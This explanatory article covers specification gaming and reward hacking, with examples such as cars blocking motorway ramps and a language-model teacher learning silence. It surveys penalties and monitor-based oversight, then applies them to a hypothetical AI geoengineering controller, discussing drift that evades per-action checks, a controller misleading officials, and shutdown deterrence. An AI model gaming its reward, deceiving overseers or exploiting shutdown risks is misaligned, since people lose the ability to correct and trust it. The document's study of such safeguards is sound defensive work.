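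*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks with faulty scores, using recordings of people as the ordinary behaviour. In one task, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right. A system that maximised those points stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. The quantilisers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation of people in two, but the strictest version did much better than imitation in the third, which involved a hopping robot.

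### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Developers of language models often use a related method, in which they train a model to earn a reward but subtract a penalty if it drifts too far from the model they started with. The usual measure of drift is *KL divergence*, which is large when the trained model often does things the original would rarely do.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured how much such penalties reduced performance. In one simulation, self-driving cars earned a reward for the average speed of traffic. Without a penalty, they learned to block a motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while cars on the ramps stayed stuck. The table scores each system on what its designers actually wanted, and higher scores are better. The traffic and blood sugar scores are in thousands.

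| Task | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not reported |

The penalty prevented disaster in every task. It also kept about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and blood sugar tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions. It might keep similarly little of the possible improvement with a climate goal that left out rainfall.

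These results come from a penalty that compares the situations a system gets into. The standard penalty compares individual actions, so it can miss small changes that add up to a large one. In the blood sugar task, a system could give slightly less insulin each time, so that every dose looked normal while the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. A climate controller could similarly cause a large change in the climate by raising its dose slightly every year.

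Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the best penalty strength they tried, which they could identify because they knew the true goal. *MONA* (2025) points out that the right strength is hard to judge if overseers can't detect when a system is exploiting its reward.

The ordinary behaviour that a system is kept close to may be a model's imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to such a model does not guarantee that the system will act as people do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out simple actions that people would never take, and a system seeking reward can exploit those actions with little penalty.

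Cohen and colleagues demonstrated part of this with a language model that played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded happier. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the penalty fell on the first few silences. A climate controller would constantly face unfamiliar situations. The researchers propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, but nobody yet knows how to build one at a useful scale.

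*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a different failure, which can occur when a reward occasionally overrates an outcome by an enormous amount. A system can then increase its reward by seeking out those errors so rarely that its behaviour hardly changes. Capping the reward prevents this. A temperature score has a natural cap, because no result can be better than hitting the target exactly.

### Tests on language models and agents

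Some recent work tries to correct the reward instead of restraining the model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that language models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. It also found that the penalty was unnecessary with a pessimistic reward model, which is meant to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. The test involved answers to prompts, not long series of actions.

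*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation for agents. It replaces the extra goals with several weaker AI models that act as overseers. Each overseer scores every available action, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default. The penalty's weight, λ, rises after each violation and falls after each acceptable action, at a rate that keeps violations near a level the operator chooses.

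The test used *MACHIAVELLI*, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each checking for a different kind of harm. The table gives averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
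| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about two fifths with no measurable loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. In a separate coding test, the method also kept harmful changes close to the chosen rate, though with a larger loss of working code.

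Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It is also poorly suited to a climate controller because it becomes cautious only after someone reports harm. They prove a limit on the violation rate that allows for late reports, but if a controller made one decision a year and harm took 20 years to detect, the limit would let the rate over 50 years exceed its target by about 40 percentage points.

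Agents could also learn to repair damage. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built 50 tasks in which something had already gone wrong on a computer, such as a leak of personal data. They used people's judgements to train a model that chooses among recovery plans. People would prefer the recovery of an agent using this model to that of the unaided agent about two times in three (a lead of 120 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players).

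People often disagreed about what made a recovery plan good. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall, they favoured quick, narrowly targeted fixes over thorough ones. That preference may suit a computer, but a geoengineering controller that had learned it might respond to a failed monsoon by stopping the injections at once.

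### Limits on how a climate system operates

None of these methods is reliable enough when the atmosphere is at stake, so a government that used an AI controller would also need limits that worked even if the controller's goal was wrong. No one has tried such limits on a real cooling programme, but the simulations suggest what they would have to do.

One way is to cap how fast the dose can change. At 0.11 °C per million tonnes, a cap of 0.2 million tonnes a year would keep the programme from changing the temperature by more than about 0.2 °C per decade. If faulty thermometers made the world look 0.1 °C too warm, an uncapped controller might add 0.9 million tonnes at once. A capped controller would take almost five years to add that much, giving people several chances to find the fault.

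Under the cap, a programme that needed 12.5 million tonnes a year would take more than 60 years to reach full strength. Raising the cap to 0.5 million tonnes would shorten that to 25 years but allow more than twice the rate of change. Operators would also need an exception for volcanic eruptions. One the size of Pinatubo's could add more than a year's supply of droplets in a few days, and operators would want to cut their own injections quickly until those droplets fell out.

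Officials could approve every adjustment the controller proposes. This would be a useful safeguard only if they understood the adjustments, so they might have to accept a strategy with fewer settings, even if it was slightly less effective. They should also see forecasts for effects that the controller's score leaves out, such as changes in ozone and regional rainfall. Publishing those forecasts in advance would let others check them later.

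Governments could also separate planning from execution. The AI would propose a dose but have no connection to the aircraft. A simple program with fixed limits would pass on only the doses that officials had signed. This would remove most of the AI's direct physical power and add little work, because the dose rarely changes. The AI could still mislead the officials.

For that reason, a separate organisation should measure the results with instruments that neither the controller nor its operators can alter. It should use different climate models from the controller's, and any AI reviewers it uses should not be copies of the controller. Shifts in rainfall would still take a long time to detect, so monitoring can't replace the cap.

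### Why an instant off switch is dangerous

Cutting the power is the safest emergency control for most machines, but shutting down the fleet in a large cooling programme this way could cause a termination shock, the rapid warming that follows when the cooling suddenly stops.

The danger of stopping suddenly also gives a bad controller some protection. Governments that suspected it of harming the monsoon might hesitate to shut it down because they feared the rapid warming that would follow, even if it did nothing to resist. The more warming the programme masked, the stronger that protection would be.

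Governments could solve much of the problem by controlling the AI and the flights separately. One switch would disconnect the AI immediately, while the fleet carried on with the last approved dose. Operators would then follow a phase-out schedule that people had worked out before the programme began and could run without the AI. Grounding the whole fleet would require the agreement of several governments.

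The phase-out would need money, crews and spare aircraft for decades. Operators could rehearse by disconnecting the AI for a few months every year, which would also show whether people still knew how to run the programme themselves.

Limiting the total cooling would make all of this easier. Below about 0.3 °C, or 2.7 million tonnes a year, people could stop the flights abruptly without causing a termination shock, by the stricter of the two thresholds that Tang and Kemp cite. But a limit that low would give up nearly four fifths of the cooling in a 1.4 °C programme.

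No law requires any of these limits. A government in a hurry to cool the planet would probably drop the caps first, because they delay and reduce the cooling.
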